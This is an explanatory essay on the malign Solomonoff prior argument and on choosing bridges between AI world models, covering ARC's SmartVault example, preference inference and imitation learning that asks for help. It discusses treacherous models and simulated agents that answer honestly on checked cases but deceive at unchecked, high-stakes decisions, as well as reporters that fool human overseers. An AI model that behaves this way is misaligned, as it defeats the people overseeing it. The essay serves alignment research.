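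In the discussion *What is paul-boxing?*, the proposal's author describes its two main ideas. One is to put a person in a box, record everything she receives and does in response, and take the simplest model consistent with the record. The other is to work out what she would do in a favourable environment, with a computer to help her, and use the outcome to define the AI's goal. The AI would only have to reason about what this process would produce, not run it.

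Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

The selection rule applies at the first step, where there is little relevant evidence. The record covers a person's time in a box, but the definition depends on what her model does in an imaginary environment, perhaps over years of thought. The record therefore leaves most of the situations that matter unchecked. A thermostat's log is a better check on its bridge, because most evenings resemble the logged ones.

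Minds may also be fragile, so that a slightly wrong model of a person would produce nonsense. *What is paul-boxing?* argues that this would make a person easier to specify, because a few observations would rule out models that behave visibly wrongly. This is a good answer for accidental errors, but it does not help with a model that reproduces the person exactly and changes her surroundings later, or with agents who take care to answer as she would.

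According to the same reply, the box was never really necessary, and later ideas have mostly superseded it. The reply recommends against defining values directly through a description of a mind. A weak description of people can still support an instruction such as "when the time comes, ask people", because less of the description then has to be right.

*extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects to the whole approach on the grounds that Christiano had formalised a way of handing the problem to simulated humans, who would then have to do all the hard work. Its alternative is to identify the human decision procedure through neuroscience, idealise it by its own standards, and give the resulting utility function to the AI. But this plan also has to find the right target. A decision procedure mixes what someone wants with the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, so the plan needs a way to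 tell them apart.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* mentions a more desperate proposal that doesn't rely on a person. This is Christiano's suggestion of a "hail mary", in which humanity uses the universal prior to construct a utility function that will control the entire future. Few decisions could matter more to simulated agents, so Xu expects the resulting function to represent some simulated universe. He adds that if civilisations that never meet can bargain by reasoning about one another, the function might still contain a fraction of human values, but he doesn't estimate how large a fraction.

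The 2012 proposal is less exposed to simulated agents because they would have to match a detailed record of one person. Describing their world, how they receive the question, their output channel and their aim would also have to take fewer bits in total than the shortest program for her judgement. They may manage this, because nobody knows how to write a short program for a person's judgement in arbitrary situations. The program would have to describe her brain in detail, or simulate a world and find her in it. Unless the makers supply a model that already contains her, finding her takes long directions, and simulated agents may again be able to offer shorter ones.

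### What an AI knows and what a person would say

A wrong program can be chosen even when no simulated agents steer the choice. The 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues at ARC gives an example in which the designers want facts and collect human judgements as evidence for them. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people, and some of those actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake.

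The designers therefore train a reporter to infer from the predictor's internal state whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on simple cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and a person watching the video can tell what happened.

Christiano and colleagues make the possible outcomes precise by supposing that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The human's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might have one for the contents of each point in space. The direct translator computes the human's variable from the predictor's by checking which points contain diamond. The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions. The two agree in simple cases, but when a thief fools the camera, only the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone.

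If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does, because it makes the same mistakes. With 10,000 labelled cases, the two-part code uses about 13 bits to identify one mistake and about 111 to identify ten. A direct translator that disagrees with ten mistaken labels must therefore be more than 111 bits shorter than the human simulator to be chosen.

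Even with perfect labels, the direct translator may be longer than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues give an example set in the Game of Life. The predictor models individual cells. Its human users see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid, and think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The direct translator must store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly.

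Suppose, with invented figures, that there are five objects of 50 cells each, at one bit per cell. The translator's patterns take 250 bits, and the human simulator's rules of behaviour take 1,000. With 1,000 cells per object, the patterns take 5,000 bits, and the rules might take 1,500. The human simulator is then 3,500 bits shorter than the translator, although it contains no agents who want anything from the designers. The example assumes that the translator must write out its patterns. If a short search could find them, for instance by looking for the smallest pattern that moves in a certain way, they might take far fewer bits.

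ARC later considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, which might favour a reporter that really uses that state. But a human simulator can make its answers depend on the state without translating any of it. It works out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then picks one using the state as a source of random numbers.

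Predicting what the occupant would say about her comfort may be the wrong target if she doesn't know the relevant facts. If she is asked about a room with a carbon monoxide leak, she may call it comfortable because she can't smell the gas. Her makers presumably want the answer she would give if she knew about the leak, so they need to translate the facts before they can use a model of her judgement.

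Researchers who study the internals of neural networks face a similar choice between interpretations. If a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, they can read the answer from that neuron. Christiano and colleagues worry that when a concept is a very complicated function of the internal state, a reporter could in effect invent the structure that researchers hope to find.

Researchers would then have to check whether their interpretations of different parts of the network are consistent, and judge which interpretation is less likely to rely on concepts made up from scratch. Christiano and colleagues think that anyone who could define these checks completely would also have a plausible way to train the reporter. Without such a definition, it is uncertain whether a given set of methods will still work on more powerful models.

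### Preferences and mistakes

Even if the makers overcome all these difficulties and obtain a program that predicts exactly what the occupant would do in every possible situation, they may still not know what she wants. Every evening she turns the heating up to 26 degrees and falls asleep, then wakes up too hot and complains about the bill. She may like 26 degrees and enjoy complaining, or she may prefer 21 and set the heating higher out of impatience.

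Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), proved that a preference for simplicity does not settle such questions. They describe a person's behaviour as a policy, which specifies an action for every situation. A reward function scores each action by how good it is for the person, and a planner turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her irrationality. A pair of planner and reward function fits if the planner turns that reward function into her actual policy.

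Some of the pairs that fit are degenerate: they reproduce her behaviour without sensibly separating her wishes from her mistakes. The table compares three of them with a reasonable pair for the occupant. The last column is only an illustration.

| Planner | Reward function | What an AI might do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: acts as she does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
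| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternatives | Help with every impulse |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternatives | Stop her from doing whatever she is about to do |
| Impatient and forgetful | Comfort, minus the cost of heating | Turn the heating down once she is asleep |

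Write π for her policy, p for a planner and R for a reward function. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

for a constant c₁ that covers the instruction to do this. In the other direction, a short program can build any of the three degenerate pairs from the policy, so

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂

Together, these show that a degenerate pair is at most c₁ + c₂ bits longer than the shortest pair that fits, however long the policy is.

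A reasonable pair is probably longer. One can compute from it both the policy and the occupant's bias, which is the amount by which each of her actions falls short of the best one available. The bias is trivial for the degenerate pairs, since it is 0 everywhere for the first two and −1 at every step for the anti-greedy one. For the reasonable pair it takes a complicated value in almost every situation, and the pair has to contain this information as well as the policy.

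This second step depends on the bias being hard to compute from the policy. Perhaps the shortest program for her policy simulates a brain in which one part represents what she wants. A reasonable pair might then need only 200 more bits to point to that part. But the pair would still be 200 bits longer than the policy, and the degenerate pairs need no such pointer.

Observing her further does not help, because all the pairs predict the same actions in every situation. The SmartVault's designers could distinguish their two reporters with a case in which the camera misleads people and someone knows the truth. But here the makers need an assumption about how behaviour relates to preferences, for example that her complaints the next morning count for more than her choice the night before. Without such an assumption, an indifferent planner is compatible with any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann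 conclude that an AI acting on its best guess could serve the person's real preferences almost as badly as possible.

The result does not count against a program that only has to reproduce her judgement, because her judgement is part of her policy and all the pairs agree about it. Asking a person what to do has this advantage over inferring what she wants, and Christiano and colleagues sketch a newer way of defining a utility function that relies on it. A person looks only at what would happen to her over the next 24 hours, such as whether she eats and stays safe, and chooses whom to trust with later decisions, usually the person she will be tomorrow. That person chooses in turn, and after many steps the last one evaluates the AI's plan. Small errors could accumulate, but Christiano and colleagues think people already run this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they will become.

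### What simulated agents add

Failures that don't involve agents follow a rule. The sensor map is wrong when the sun shines on the sensor, and the human simulator is wrong when the evidence would mislead a person. Designers who think of the rule can test for it. Simulated agents can pass the same tests and give a false answer only when it benefits them most. The program doesn't need instructions to do this because the agents decide to do it themselves, as Xu argues in the case of prediction.

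The difference is smaller if a capable planner uses the bridge. A human simulator has no plans of its own, but the SmartVault's AI searches through many actions for one that looks good. This search can find the rare cases in which the reporter is wrong, so the errors occur where they do the most harm even though nobody intended them. Simulated agents could cause similar harm even in a system that does no searching, such as a program that answers one important question.

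Simulated agents could also defeat a defence against manipulation that Christiano and colleagues suggest. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides to devote his time to making paperclips and can find nothing wrong with how he reached this view. The defence assumes that such manipulation is rare unless someone selects it carefully. The AI considers many versions of the viewer who saw different advertisements, all of which he would have considered equally acceptable beforehand. Almost none of these versions cares much for paperclips, so the AI disregards the one who does. But if simulated agents control the program that predicts what the versions will think, they can alter all of them at once.

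Simulated agents may even change whose wishes the AI tries to satisfy. In a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy describes seven wizards who summon a godlike being to save their world. Their spell gives it a strong desire to help whoever summoned it. The being, a Cartesian agent, wonders why it is having these experiences and not a milkmaid's. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation and that the simulators are its true summoners, so it sets out to serve them. Its desire has not changed, but it now takes "whoever summoned me" to mean the simulators.

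One commenter replied that a person in this position would want to help the wizard standing in front of her as well as her summoner in the abstract. An AI could have several such motives and act only on plans that satisfy all of them. Kosoy answered that if the AI stopped at the slightest conflict, it would never do anything, and that if it tolerated small conflicts, the malign hypotheses would dominate its decisions because a Cartesian agent finds them so much more probable. Her answer is weaker for a goal that picks out a particular person in a fixed world model, because the question of which universe the AI is in doesn't arise there.

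If agents deliberately choose when to cause an error, it may never appear in a test. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* instead proposes using a neural network's weights to estimate how often it will behave unacceptably, without waiting for an example. This would suit a bridge that goes wrong only once. A bridge containing a civilisation would be an especially hard case, though, because there may be no way to predict its inhabitants' decisions much faster than by running their world.

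## Could simulated agents identify a particular choice and afford to steer it?

Simulated agents can steer a choice only if they can work out that someone is making it and get an answer into the right place, using no more resources than they are willing to spend. Critics have doubted that agents can meet any of these conditions, but they nearly always assume a user who predicts a long stream of observations. Someone choosing a bridge between two fixed models may do so only once and leave few records of the choice. Nobody seems to have worked out how the objections apply to that case, so the comparisons with bridges below are inferences.

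### Can agents simulate someone who uses the universal prior?

No program can compute the universal prior. In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that this is a problem for agents who live inside a program and are supposed to search other universes for people who use the prior. People in a computable universe can use only an approximation of it, and the agents can't simulate an uncomputable universe. So the agents can affect the universal prior but can't work out which effects they want, and they may have no effect on the procedures they can simulate.

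Speed is also a problem. Suppose the agents find a user whose approximation runs many programs, including the one that contains the agents' own world. To follow this user, they must simulate a world that simulates them. Most of the computing goes to irrelevant galaxies and the user's other programs, so the copy of their world runs far behind the original. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the user reads their output, that moment is in their own distant past and they can't change what they output.

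One commenter replied that manipulating people does not require simulating them. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without simulating the government. The commenter suggested assuming, as an idealisation, that the agents approximate the universal prior well.

nostalgebraist answered with an example from fluid dynamics. The thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing takes up almost no space, but a theory that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. Agents who approximate the universal prior have to consider users who approximate it too, whose programs contain agents with a still coarser approximation, and so on. Small errors might grow along the way. The commenter agreed that this was the crux but thought, without great confidence, that the errors would probably stay small. Some chess programs can't follow every line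 in which each player thinks about the other's thinking, yet they play quite well even if they assume that both sides move at random beyond a certain depth. The commenter concluded that it is often reasonable to treat the approximations deep inside the argument as if they were exact.

The discussion also covered reflective oracles, which answer questions about randomised programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The answers must be consistent with what the programs then do. Another participant worried that agents could send only noise through such an oracle, because if they try to do the opposite of what it predicts, only random behaviour is consistent. The first commenter replied that agents who don't try to defy the prediction may do better. If they have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent, the oracle still narrows the choice by 99 bits. Nobody produced a formal model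 that would settle the matter.

Charlie Steiner had suggested a way around the problem in *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal* (2022), which LessWrong lists among the variations on Christiano's argument. The agents could simulate a universe that is computable except for one device that supplies the universal prior, and stop just before the device is first used. They then need to know only what data the user feeds in. To continue past that point, they can simulate what follows each possible answer, with a penalty of one bit for every bit of the answer. Honest programs incur the same penalty, because they can't compute the answer either.

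Perhaps neither the agents nor the user needs to run simulations. Another commenter imagined an AI with a naive component that asks where in the space of possible worlds it is most likely to be, and then believes the answer. The AI could find that answer by general reasoning, which the agents could anticipate. nostalgebraist found this version much easier to accept but wondered who would fall for it. If everyone is inside some program and trying to find out which, the manipulators are also potential victims, and they would all be better off if nobody manipulated anyone. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu describes a similar symmetry, but notes that it would break in a universe with so much computing power that people could start using a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone thought of it.

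The agents would still need to know which approximation the user has. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that computable approximations do not always converge, so two users with the same data might keep making different predictions. This problem does not affect Matolcsi's version of the argument in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, where an oracle simply considers whether it is in a simulation.

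Speed is less of a problem for a bridge. If the program gives the agents both models and a state to translate, they don't have to find a user and keep up with her, and they can take as long as they like over the translation. The loop returns only if the new model includes the designers at the moment they choose the bridge.

The designers' own limits matter more, though. They can't compute description lengths exactly, so they will search a limited set of programs for a limited time. To discover that the agents' bridge fits a log of 1,000 cases, they would have to run the history of a civilisation 1,000 times, at least from the point where the program inserts the state. They avoid this extra computation if the new model already contains capable agents and they are running it anyway.

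### Can agents guess where the program reads its output?

In 2021 Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argued that simulated agents could not know how to influence their program's output. He pictured their world on the work tapes of a Turing machine, where the machine does its calculations. The machine writes its predictions on a separate output tape, and nothing on that tape affects the work tapes, so agents could learn every law of their world without learning the rules for output. In his example there are 80 such rules, each of which writes a 0, writes a 1 or does nothing. There are 3^80 possible sets of rules, and specifying one takes about 127 bits.

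Intelligence doesn't help the agents find the channel, because on average they can do no better than guess according to the prior. A program therefore saves nothing by having its agents find the channel instead of specifying it directly. Cohen also doubted that sensible agents would act on such a guess. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely one writes a 0, so the agents can't tell whether an action will help them.

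Christiano replied that the honest program needs an unlikely output rule too. None of the 3^80 sets of rules reads a camera, and any rule that does must be much longer. He supposed, for illustration, that one rule in 2^1000 reads a particular camera, while one in 2^600 reads the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. The agents could also send the same message in several ways at once, such as through particle collisions and the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. He expected them to do at least as well as they would by guessing at random, since that was only one of their options.

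He didn't think the symmetry between 0 and 1 mattered. Suppose the data so far are 0110 and the agents want the user to expect a 1 next, so they send 01101. If the channel reverses every digit, the output is 10010, which contradicts the data at the first bit, so the program drops out. The agents lose their influence through that channel, but they don't make the user expect a 0.

Cohen conceded that if agents write a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere in their world, that string becomes more likely to appear in the output, so their control is severely limited but not zero. He then compared the program containing the agents with one that contains a direct instruction to predict the kinds of data that matter to decision-makers. Christiano had expected this instruction to be long, but Cohen guessed it would take about 30 bits. He left out the bits needed to single out the user's camera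 from the other important sources of data, because both programs must do this.

| What the program has to cover | Cohen's range, in bits | His best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 10–50 | 18 |
| The output has not yet begun | 10–30 | 18 |
| They guess correctly about a channel they can control | 18–150 | 40 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 8–35 | 15 |
| They decide to deceive the user | 1–12 | 5 |
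| Total with agents | | 96 |
| Direct instruction, without agents | 18–100 | 30 |

On these guesses, the honest program is 66 bits shorter. Christiano observed that assigning 20 bits to the two decisions together implies that only one civilisation in a million would attempt this, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. He also proposed replacing the first three rows with a program that would take fewer bits. It would scan many worlds for beacons, which are patterns that agents have built so that such programs will find them. He was confident that this would be simpler than scanning for important decisions.

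Cohen accepted that beacons would save a significant number of bits, and he lowered his guess for the third row to 25. But his first impression was that the two kinds of scanning differed by no more than 8 to 15 bits. They did not resolve this. Although the dispute began with an apparent proof that the agents were helpless, the remaining disagreement was over guesses about the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

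Cohen's argument depends on the agents learning nothing about how their world connects to the output. That is less plausible if the bridge delivers each state to them, because they can see where it arrives. A short program might well read their reply from the same place. They would still have to guess which signal means "warm" and which means "cold", but that takes only about one bit. Christiano wrote in 2018 that he had thought less about programs with an input, but would be surprised if the input made much difference.

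If the agents instead send out a program and never see the input, Cohen's objection is stronger than it is for prediction, because they would have to guess the format of the two models as well as the channel. His comparison with a direct instruction matters less here, because the intended bridge doesn't need such an instruction.

### Are the simple channels within reach, and are they worth the cost?

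Agents may know of a channel and still be unable to use it. Xu points out that most of our universe is beyond humanity's reach, so we probably can't influence most of the simple ways to read bits from it. He answers, as he does for channels that start too early, that an honest program also has to use an awkward channel.

Speed could be another obstacle. A program might read a cell in the Game of Life at every tick, and agents could hardly simulate the Earth fast enough to set it correctly each time. Xu replies that they could finish the simulation first and broadcast the results later. If their physics prevents them from controlling a cell at every tick, they will look for the simplest channel they can control. Speed matters less for a bridge, because it needs only one answer for each state and its program can wait until the agents have finished.

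A more serious objection is that the agents might not think the simulations worth the effort. The LessWrong user X4vier raised this doubt in *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign* (2018). The agents would have to simulate all kinds of universes to find the important users, and perhaps their own universe to find likely channels. In return they would get a small influence over someone's beliefs, and they would be competing with rivals who wanted something else. They might prefer to use their computing power to run happy copies of themselves.

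Christiano thought the agents would need only modest resources because they could do the calculations once and send the results through many channels. In reply to the point about rivals, he argued that if few civilisations try to influence the prior, each gains a lot, which gives others a reason to join in. The rewards become small only when manipulators already hold most of the weight, and by then the prior is malign. X4vier was persuaded. In this reply, however, Christiano assumed that the first civilisation to try would gain enough to justify the resources it used.

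Xu adds that the resources required are roughly fixed, whereas the influence extends to many universes. He makes an exception for decisions that depend on very precise historical details. Christiano agreed that such details were probably the hardest part for the agents, and conceded that this difficulty might make the true universal prior benign when someone conditions it on real data. He didn't think it would protect an AI that reasons approximately, because the AI would be no better than the simulators at telling an exact history from a merely plausible one.

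Rivals with opposing aims might also cancel out one another's influence. Xu doubts this, partly because weight falls so quickly with length that one simple universe may have most of the influence on any given reference machine. Civilisations with different values may also care about different decisions, so few may compete over any one decision. If the designers use only the shortest bridge, rivals can't cancel out one another's influence.

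Agents get only one chance to steer a bridge, but many chances to steer a stream of predictions. However, the bridge may determine what an AI pursues from then on, so one success could be worth more to them than a long series of false predictions. The objection that steering takes too many resources is therefore weaker for such a bridge than for a minor one, such as the thermostat's, especially if the agents must reconstruct the history of the thermostat's makers to identify the choice.

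### What must both universes be like?

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists conditions for the user's universe as well as for the agents'. Wyeth thinks the user's universe must be computable and preferably simple, since otherwise the agents would need far more simulations to cover it. The user must also be able to reason about the agents, which is presumably hard, and she may manage it only approximately.

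Another of his conditions is that the agents may have to coordinate with agents in other universes who are trying the same thing. This could be difficult, because no computable universe contains an oracle for the universal prior, and without one, agents in different universes may struggle to reason about each other.

| Condition | For one bridge between fixed models |
|---|---|
| The agents' universe is simple | Still needed, unless the new model already contains them |
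| Intelligent life evolves there, fairly soon | The same |
| The agents care about other universes | Still needed, though one success may be worth more |
| They have computing power to spare | Easier if the program gives them the two models |
| They coordinate with similar universes | Not needed if only the shortest bridge counts |
| The user's universe is computable and simple | Not needed, since both models are given |
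| The user can reason about the agents | Not needed, but the designers' search must be able to find and run their program |

A long list of conditions need not handicap the agents by many bits. In his 2018 exchange with X4vier, Christiano remarked that it hardly matters if something is difficult in 90 per cent of universes, unless many separate obstacles like this add up. Each such obstacle adds 3.3 bits to the handicap, so seven independent ones would add only 23. To rule out the agents, the list would have to contain at least one condition that almost no simple universe meets. The evolution of intelligent life might be one, since nobody knows how rare it is.

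One commenter on Wyeth's post objected that the user could not know what her simulators wanted, much like an objection raised against Matolcsi's oracle. Wyeth replied that Solomonoff induction would predict the agents' values if there were only one universe like theirs, and that even several such universes might push in a common direction. The objection is weak against a bridge, because a bridge gives the agents' answers whether or not the user knows what they want.

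Another commenter suggested that the agents might live in the future of the user's own universe and reuse records of her data. A camera that runs for years may leave a large archive, but the choice of a bridge might leave only a short program and a log, and the designers could delete the log. Agents who rely on records would then find a bridge harder to target than a prediction stream.

### A choice that happens only once

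Steiner had expected the universal prior not to be particularly malign, because simple worlds whose inhabitants could interfere seemed far too scarce to cover all the complicated worlds they might target. He changed his mind after estimating the number of bits involved. He thinks describing our universe might take only a few hundred bits, and describing the design of a simple computer a few thousand at most. But an honest program must also pick out one particular computer from all those of the same design, in every branch of the quantum multiverse, and he expects this to take many more bits. The agents need only pick out one of the universal prior's users.

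The agents' advantage therefore depends on how rare users of the universal prior are. If only one person in our universe uses it, the agents can identify her with little more than a description of our universe. If a trillion people use it, the agents may need another 40 bits to pick out one of them. If everyone like her uses it, the agents gain no advantage. The first person to discover the prior and use it for a crucial decision would still be easy to specify, however many people used it later.

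A uniquely important choice of bridge resembles this last case. In one of the invented examples for fixed models, the agents lost to a 500-bit bridge mainly because specifying their target took 900 bits. If the first AI to replace its world model used a bridge that mattered to the whole future, the agents might single out that choice in far fewer bits. The intended bridge still requires no such specification, so rarity reduces the agents' disadvantage without putting them ahead.

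Steiner regards the problem as mostly a curiosity, because nobody has a device that supplies the universal prior. Training a neural network of fixed size, for example, ignores worlds too large for it to simulate. When a commenter suggested that an AI could still speculate about the agents' wishes, Steiner answered that beings in a simple universe need not have simple desires, and that even someone who knew their desires could rarely tell which string of bits would serve them. He allowed for odd exceptions, such as a bomb that would destroy the universe if the output were 1.

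Another commenter doubted that a universe with enough computing power for all these simulations could be simple. Steiner pointed out that a short program can run every possible program, a few steps at a time. The commenter replied that this would be extraordinarily slow, and that all the necessary work would have to happen before the output was read.

A third commenter hoped that an AI would refuse on principle to give in to threats from simulators, who would then have no reason to make any. Steiner basically agreed. But this defence works only if the AI notices that someone is trying to influence it. A bridge labels some states "warm" and others "cold", so an AI that uses it may never see a threat.

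The program for a bridge starts afresh for each state, so agents inside it can't remember earlier questions or count them to find out whether the checking is over. In a prediction stream, each new bit comes with the whole history of the data, but agents in a bridge must judge from a single state whether it belongs to the log. If the thermostat's log covers only last winter, they can tell that a state with a calendar showing next July isn't in it. If nothing in the state distinguishes a checked evening from an unchecked one, any false answer might rule out their bridge.

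## Do more data and more checking remove malign bridges?

Checking a case exposes any simulated agents who answer it falsely, so a designer might hope to remove such agents by checking more cases. A theorem supports this hope for prediction.

### What a long record guarantees

In a review posted under Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the theorem counts against the malign prior argument. In any computable world, Solomonoff induction eventually predicts as well as the best program for that world. If the agents in some program mispredict, a more accurate program gains weight relative to theirs, so in the long run they can only predict well. Concentrating on users whose reference machine makes the agents' program short only delays this.

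Suppose the agents' program is 30 bits shorter than the honest one. The agents can use the whole lead on one confident false prediction, after which their program no longer fits the data. Or they can make smaller distortions, such as assigning a probability of 60 per cent to events whose true probability is 50 per cent. Each distortion of this size uses up about 0.03 bits of the lead on average, so they could make about a thousand before the honest program caught up. Wentworth concluded that the problem must go away if the user supplies enough data before asking for any predictions, although the user cannot compute how much is enough.

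He also pointed out that the guarantee does not cover a world that contains a Solomonoff inductor or reacts to its predictions, because Solomonoff induction is not computable. AIXI's future inputs, for example, depend on its own actions. Someone could also use a copy of the predictor to find out what the original will predict, and then make the opposite happen every time. Random guessing would then do better than Solomonoff induction. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If agents predict that a bank will fail, and its depositors believe them and withdraw their money, the bank fails and the agents lose no weight.

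Wentworth inferred that malign agents among the hypotheses can take over only under certain outside conditions, such as feedback loops. He expected the problem to disappear once researchers had a good general treatment of predictors that are part of the world they predict. Christiano did not see why it would, and thought that replacing Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle would leave the same problem.

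### Decisions that nobody can check

Christiano mainly replied that the agents do not need a feedback loop if they can recognise important decisions that nobody will check. They can predict honestly everywhere else, so no amount of data will count against them. He agreed that the malign prior would not matter if the user got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

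Wentworth liked this framing, but thought that feedback mattered mainly as information. If a user knows the right answers for some class of decisions and can find examples, she can put them into the data in advance. Agents who planned to lie about that class would then lose their weight before anyone relied on them. He conceded that if she can find examples only by running into them, the first one could be fatal.

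Designers who use a bridge often do not know the right answers themselves. The SmartVault's designers want to know whether the diamond is still there after a thief has fooled the cameras. The thermostat's makers want to know what the occupant would think of a gas leak she cannot smell. A log could cover a million ordinary evenings without including a case like these, and the large-data guarantee only covers the answer for the next ordinary evening.

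When the makers can find the right answer but the important states are rare, more random checks help only slowly. If the agents answer falsely at one state in a million, 1,000 random checks have a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a state. It takes about three million checks to raise the chance to 95 per cent. The makers can do better by choosing which states to check, but only if they think of the right ones. Because the new world model is fixed, they can construct any state they like, such as a cold house with the sun on the sensor, instead of waiting for it to occur.

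### Acting only where the bridges agree

The makers may not need to eliminate the agents' bridge if they never rely on a single bridge. They could keep every bridge whose total score (length plus corrections) is within d bits of the lowest, and have the heating system act on an answer only when all of these bridges give it. Otherwise, the system would ask a person or do nothing.

If the intended bridge is in the set, this rule ensures that the system acts only on intended answers, because whenever all the bridges agree about a state, they agree with the intended bridge. This holds however many of the other bridges contain agents and however well those agents coordinate. In a mixture, by contrast, enough malign bridges can outweigh the intended one, and a rule that picks the shortest bridge can fail because a malign bridge is one bit shorter. The agents can still block an action by disagreeing,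 however, and they may want to, for example to keep a heating system off on a freezing night.

The rule would also help with the sensor map, which involves no agents. With the uncorrected log, the room map scored 38 bits worse than the sensor map, so a d of 38 would keep both. The system would then ask for help whenever the two disagreed.

However, the number of bridges in the set can double with every bit added to d. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about a similar method, Christiano observed that if a treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, there must be around 2^100 treacherous models shorter than the intended one, because one can make them by adding bits to the first. If the added bits do nothing, the new models agree with the first and cause no trouble, but added bits can also change the answers.

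An invented example shows how badly this can turn out, even without agents. A simple scrambling rule gives every state a number from 1 to 8,192. For each number m, we add to the shortest bridge the instruction "give the opposite answer at states with number m". If the instruction takes 20 bits and m takes 13, this produces 8,192 new bridges, each 33 bits longer than the original. A checked case contradicts only the bridge whose m matches the state's number, so a log of 1,000 cases leaves at least 7,192 of them with a perfect record. With d at 33, the system would have to ask for help at about seven out of eight new states. The makers would need about 80,000 random checks to contradict all of these bridges, and each further bit of d would slightly more than double that number.

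So d must be large enough to include the intended bridge and small enough for the bridges to agree often. The makers cannot calculate the right value because they do not know how far behind the intended bridge is.

### Learning from a demonstrator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved guarantees for a related rule. In their setup, a program called the imitator learns to act as a person called the demonstrator would. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator choose an action. It then ranks the models by weight. A model is in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it.

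For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to that action. It takes each action with that minimum probability and, with the remaining probability, asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose one model assigns a 90 per cent probability to the demonstrator turning the heating on, and another assigns 60 per cent. The minimum is 60 per cent for turning it on and 10 per cent for leaving it off, so the imitator asks 30 per cent of the time.

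Let w be the prior weight of the true model. The probability that the true model stays in the top set forever is at least 1 − α/w. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The sum runs over all future steps, so the imitator queries the demonstrator less and less often, although it may never stop. Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge, though the upper bound on their probability is much weaker.

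One test of the method used a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had 3^12 = 531,441 models to consider. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. If the models start with equal weight, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10^50 for this example, so the method can do far better than the theorem guarantees.

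The guarantees assume that the true model is on the list and that α is well below w, so the designers have to estimate w. If α shrinks in proportion to w, the limit grows as 1/w⁴, so each extra bit in the true model's description multiplies the limit by 16. Cohen and colleagues suggest having the imitator always ask for an initial period, because this may greatly increase the true model's weight.

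A bridge raises a further difficulty, because the true model here is a model of the demonstrator. If the thermostat's makers are the demonstrators, the imitator learns to answer as they would, including their mistakes. The SmartVault's designers would believe the fake video, so an imitator trained on their answers would become a human simulator. Asking for help protects a bridge from simulated agents only when the helper knows the answer.

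*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a different test for when to ask. Its agent acts on its own if the current state is close to relevant states it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. Applying this test to a bridge would give simulated agents less to exploit, because the distance between two states does not depend on any bridge's output. But it would work only if the right answer rarely changed between nearby states.

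### How many questions would it take?

Christiano responded to the imitation result with a hard case. There are N equally likely hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions to make. At one decision, all the wrong hypotheses give the same catastrophic action and only the correct one differs. At each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis differs from the rest, which give the right action. The catastrophic case looks like all the others because one hypothesis disagrees with the rest every time, so the only safe policy is to ask all N times. The number of questions is then proportional to 1/w, where w is the weight of the correct hypothesis. Christiano thought that the correct model of a person probably had a weight below 2^(−10^14), which would make this policy hopeless unless earlier data had raised that weight.

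Cohen thought the case was unrealistic as a description of early learning, when most wrong hypotheses fail quickly on ordinary data. In his view, the slow phase would begin only when the remaining rivals could predict correctly but erred on purpose, and the number of questions would then depend on the treacherous hypotheses' weight relative to the correct one's.

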